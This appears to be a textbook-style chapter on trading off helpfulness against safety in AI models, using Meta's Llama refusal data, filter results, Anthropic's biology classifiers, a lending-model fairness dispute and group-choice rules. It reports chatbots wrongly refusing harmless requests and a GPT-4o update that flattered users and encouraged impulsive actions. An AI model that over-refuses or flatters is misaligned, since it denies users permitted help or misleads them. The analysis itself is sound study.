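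OpenAI and Anthropic both describe arrangements of this kind. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a small set of rules is fixed, while users and the businesses that build on its models can change a larger set of defaults. A user can usually get a humorous roast despite a default policy against abuse, but can't get help making a bomb. In the October edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls harmful instructions particularly challenging because empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. An operator can therefore be a fourth party to the choice, alongside the developer, the user and anyone the answers might harm.

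### Meta's measurements of wrongful refusal

*Llama 2* (2023) reports an unusually direct test of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Meta trained six versions of a chatbot with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the available safety data, which totaled about 100,000 examples. Every version also got the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful answers. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Judging by those two averages, there was almost no trade-off, and a developer should use all the safety data.

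But the versions of Llama 2's chatbot trained with more safety data also refused more harmless requests. On ordinary requests, wrongful refusals rose from 0.006 to 0.05 percent, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts Meta had designed to look dangerous, they rose from 15 to 27 percent. The chatbot refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it treated the request as one about cocaine. When Meta asked the version with all the safety data to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, it declined to go out for a slice and lectured the user about respectful language. That answer scored 0.04 for helpfulness, compared with 0.81 for the answer from the version with half the safety data.

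How much this matters depends on how often people send such requests. If one request in a hundred looks dangerous but isn't, a rise from 15 to 27 percent means about one extra wrongful refusal in every 800 requests. The average helpfulness score would hardly change, but a nurse or a crime novelist might face refusals every day.

By the following year, Meta was treating wrongful refusals as a standard check on its safety results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding both adversarial and borderline examples in rounds while monitoring the two error rates. On questions about long documents, the largest Llama 3 model was better than one unnamed competitor on both measures. It was much safer than another but refused more harmless requests.

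Meta left part of the choice to the businesses that use its models. It released Llama Guard 3, a separate program that can check users' requests, the model's answers or both, and encouraged developers to configure it for their own purposes. The table shows its effect in English, compared with using the largest Llama 3 model alone.

| What the filter checks | Unsafe answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
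| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Answers | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Checking only requests is hard to justify. It prevents barely more unsafe answers than checking only answers does, and adds nearly four times as many wrongful refusals. In French, it is worse on both measures. Checking both requests and answers removes almost half of the unsafe answers that remain when only answers are checked, but raises wrongful refusals from 1.25 times to about twice the original rate. A developer would need to know the original rates to judge whether this is worthwhile, since doubling a rate of 1 percent is much less serious than doubling a rate of 10 percent.

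More recent research suggests that the wording of the training examples causes much of the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on bare statements of refusal with training on only the reasons for refusing. A small Llama model trained on 1,024 bare refusals answered 25 percent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the version trained on 1,024 reasons answered 67 percent. Neither version answered more than 3 percent of the harmful prompts on either of two tests. As the number of bare refusals rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 46 percent to 18 percent. A developer should therefore try rewriting the safety data before asking people how much helpfulness they would give up.

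### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

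Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It has since said this was "the wrong call". Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

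This case is weak evidence that experts should overrule users. The testers' warnings were vague, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off to somebody would probably hold back many good ones. We hear about this case because the update went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

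Users' ratings didn't measure everything that mattered to them. Someone may enjoy an answer that agrees with them and still be worse off for following it. Asking more users to rate answers in the same way wouldn't have solved this. OpenAI now says it will treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. This in effect sets a minimum standard that popularity can't outweigh, though some of the judgements behind it will still be subjective.

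### Blocking almost all biology questions

A new model can change the balance between objectives without any user asking for it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did. It also refused more harmless ones. Neither model did better on both counts, so customers who upgraded got a different trade-off between them.

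Anthropic gave a fuller explanation of its choice for Claude Fable 5, also released in 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards for all topics combined triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

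In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. This cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A separate programme gives verified life-science professionals access to other Claude models with looser safeguards, so the limits depend partly on who the user is.

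Starting with a strict setting and loosening it later makes sense here because one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. A student whose question was blocked still got an answer from another model, whereas a biological attack could kill many people who had never used Claude. The same argument is much weaker for rude jokes or bad financial advice. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but it gave no figure for how many the old and new classifiers miss. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

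### The Upstart impasse

Companies usually make these choices privately, but Upstart, an American lending company, let outsiders examine one of its choices. Upstart uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early. In December 2020, it agreed with two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. It also found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap with a small loss of accuracy.

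US law can require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory model if that model serves the lender's legitimate business needs as well as the current one. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes a disagreement between the monitor and Upstart over how to test this. The monitor estimated a likely range for the current model's accuracy and accepted any alternative whose measured accuracy fell within it. Upstart instead measured the difference in accuracy between the two models directly, along with its uncertainty.

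The two tests can produce opposite results from the same data. Suppose the current model has an accuracy score of 80, plus or minus one point, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor's test accepts the fairer model. But if both models make predictions for the same borrowers, an unusual set of borrowers affects both scores in much the same way. The half-point difference might then have an uncertainty of only 0.2 points, so Upstart could correctly say that the fairer model is less accurate.

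Relman Colfax replies that a real difference can still be too small to matter. It also argues that a fairer model will usually score slightly worse, because the developer optimised the current model for that score. A company that insists on equal accuracy will therefore rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and its search for one risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart answers that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because the lenders and investors who fund it are highly sensitive to accuracy.

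The monitor is right that the size of the loss matters more than whether it exists. But its own test doesn't measure size well either, since the width of the uncertainty range depends on how much data there is. In the invented example, five times as much data would shrink the range to less than half a point either way, and the fairer model would fail the test even though the loss was the same size. It would be better to agree on a maximum acceptable loss beforehand. Relman Colfax describes lenders who do this, for example by accepting a 5 percent fall in performance from a fairer model because they would tolerate the same fall in an ordinary model before rebuilding it.

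The evidence was mixed on how much the loss would have mattered to Upstart. The alternative performed almost identically to the current model at predicting defaults alone. The monitor expected the alternative to bring Upstart direct financial benefits, but the effects on Upstart's lenders and investors could have hurt the company indirectly.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but it refused this one and kept its own standard. Upstart says its approach can also reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor hasn't verified this. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* describes the dispute as one over a particular alternative model. The monitor says Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the final recommendation was about the test for accepting alternatives.

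There was no rule for resolving the disagreement, so Upstart got its way because it controlled the model. The advocacy organisations could argue on behalf of Black applicants but couldn't make Upstart change anything. A bargaining rule such as the Nash product wouldn't necessarily have helped them, because Upstart could keep its own model if the talks failed.

### The median favourite

When a group has agreed to choose one model together, voting can work well if the models form a natural order, such as from A to G. Suppose each person has a favourite and likes the other models less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of people is odd, the median favourite beats each of the other models in a two-way majority vote. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948.

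In order, the same nine people's favourites are B, B, B, B, C, F, F, F and F, so the middle one is C. The person who favours C is joined by the four who favour B in a vote against any more cautious model, and by the four who favour F in a vote against any more helpful one. C therefore wins every vote by at least five to four, although it is only one person's favourite.

The result can depend heavily on that one person. If their favourite changes from C to E, E becomes the median and wins every vote instead, so all nine people get a more cautious model. This is likely whenever a group is evenly split, so a developer should check the middle voters' preferences more than once.

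With the median, people gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who favours F could pretend to favour G, but the fifth name on the list would still be C. Nobody has to state a weight, either. The median's main weakness is that it ignores how much people care. If the four who favour F find C almost unusable, while the other five would hardly notice a move to E, C still wins.

The assumption about preferences can also fail, even with only two objectives. Someone with an exchange rate of 0.8 likes C best but prefers E to D, although D is closer to C, because D lies in a dent in the front. If everyone uses a weighted sum, the person with the median exchange rate is still always on the winning side of a vote between any two models, because everyone whose rate is above a certain value prefers the more helpful one.

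With three objectives, a majority vote may produce no winner. Suppose one person ranks a helpful model first, a safe one second and a brief one third. A second person ranks them safe, brief, helpful, and a third ranks them brief, helpful, safe. The helpful model beats the safe one by two votes to one, the safe one beats the brief one, and the brief one beats the helpful one. If people vote on two models at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

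### Averaging people's weights

A developer could instead ask everyone for a weight and use the average. Suppose the people who favour B put a weight of 0.85 on helpfulness, the person who favours C puts 0.6 and those who favour F put 0.15. The average is 0.51, which selects C. If the person who favours C switches to E, with a weight of 0.3, the average falls only to 0.48 and still selects C. The average therefore depends less on a single middle voter than the median does, and it partly reflects how strongly each person leans.

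However, people can influence an average by exaggerating. After that change, if the four who favour F say they want a weight of zero instead of 0.15, the average falls to 0.41 and the choice moves from C to E. The four who favour B could move it back by saying they want a weight of 1. A developer could easily end up averaging weights that don't reflect what people want.

The average also depends on how the developer records the same preferences. Suppose two people have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on helpfulness. Their average weight is 0.5, which selects C. Their exchange rates are 9 and 0.11, which average to 4.56 and select B. If the developer reports helpfulness out of 10 and converts both weights to match, the average weight selects E. Averaging can therefore select three different models from the same preferences. The median avoids this problem when the number of people is odd, because changing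 the scale doesn't change the order of people's preferences.

### Protecting whoever loses most

Some people would object to both rules because the rules can leave a minority badly served. A developer could instead pick the model that makes the largest individual loss as small as possible. A person's loss is the weighted total of their favourite model minus that of the model the group would get, with both totals calculated using that person's weights.

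| Group's model | Loss to each person who favours B | Loss to the person who favours C | Loss to each person who favours F |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| C | 1.1 | 0 | 7.5 |
| D | 5.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| E | 11.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The rule picks D, as the worst-shortfall rules for a single chooser did, because with D nobody loses more than 5.8 points. But D is nobody's favourite, and five of the nine people prefer C to D. Choosing D instead of C gives each of the four people who favour F about 1.7 more points and each of the four who favour B 4.6 fewer.

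The rule also gives a lot of power to anyone with an extreme preference. If one of the people who favour B claims to care only about helpfulness, their apparent loss rises to 10 under D but is only 4 under C. The rule then picks C, which that person actually prefers to D. And the rule assumes that a point lost by one person is as bad as a point lost by another, which their weights alone can't establish.

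The bigger question is who counts as a member of the group. All nine people in the table are users. People whom a harmful answer might injure could lose far more than anyone would lose from a less helpful chatbot. If the developer counts them too, the rule would favour G, or a model that refuses everything. This suggests applying the rule among users once a minimum standard protects everyone else, rather than using it to set that standard.

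### People who expect different futures

These rules assume that people who want different things still agree about what each model will do, but they may not. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when people have different beliefs, a machine that gives fixed weights to their interests can leave all of them worse off by their own estimates.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at zero. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from half the cake.

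A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, sharing gives the highest weighted total, so each of them gets 20. Outside that range, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person whatever colour it sees. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but one person still expects no more than 20.

Critch shows that an arrangement that is Pareto optimal by each person's own estimate must change the weights as evidence arrives. Each person's new weight is proportional to

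their original weight × the probability they had given to what the robot observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while sharing it scores 20. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and an ordinary weighted sum would be enough.

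The bet is less attractive to an outsider. Whatever colour the robot sees, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas sharing would have given them a total of 40. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong. They may be free to gamble with their own cake, but it is harder to defend two teams at a company making a similar bet with other people's safety.

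Critch's result matters little when a developer chooses once among finished models, because no later observation can change that choice. Fixed weights still work in this case, as long as the developer uses each person's own forecast of how the models will perform. For example, a security team might expect new attacks to reduce model C's safety rate from 84 to 70 percent, while the product team expects it to stay the same. Using the measured 84 percent in both teams' totals would misrepresent the security team's view.

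The result matters more if the developer can switch models later. The two teams could agree to deploy C now and replace it with E if its measured safety rate falls below 80 percent within six months. The product team expects to keep C, and the security team expects to get E, so both may prefer this to deploying D today. They would also need to agree on who measures the safety rate, because that measurement determines which team gets the model it prefers.

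That agreement makes sense even without Critch's theorem, since a fall in safety is a good reason for anyone to prefer E. The theorem's more controversial implication is that if the security team's forecast proves right, its wishes should count for more in the system's later decisions, including ones unrelated to security. Critch doesn't offer this as a complete theory of fair agreement. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and it doesn't stop them from misreporting those beliefs to gain influence. It also allows an arrangement that serves one party and ignores the other, so the parties would still have to negotiate their starting weights.
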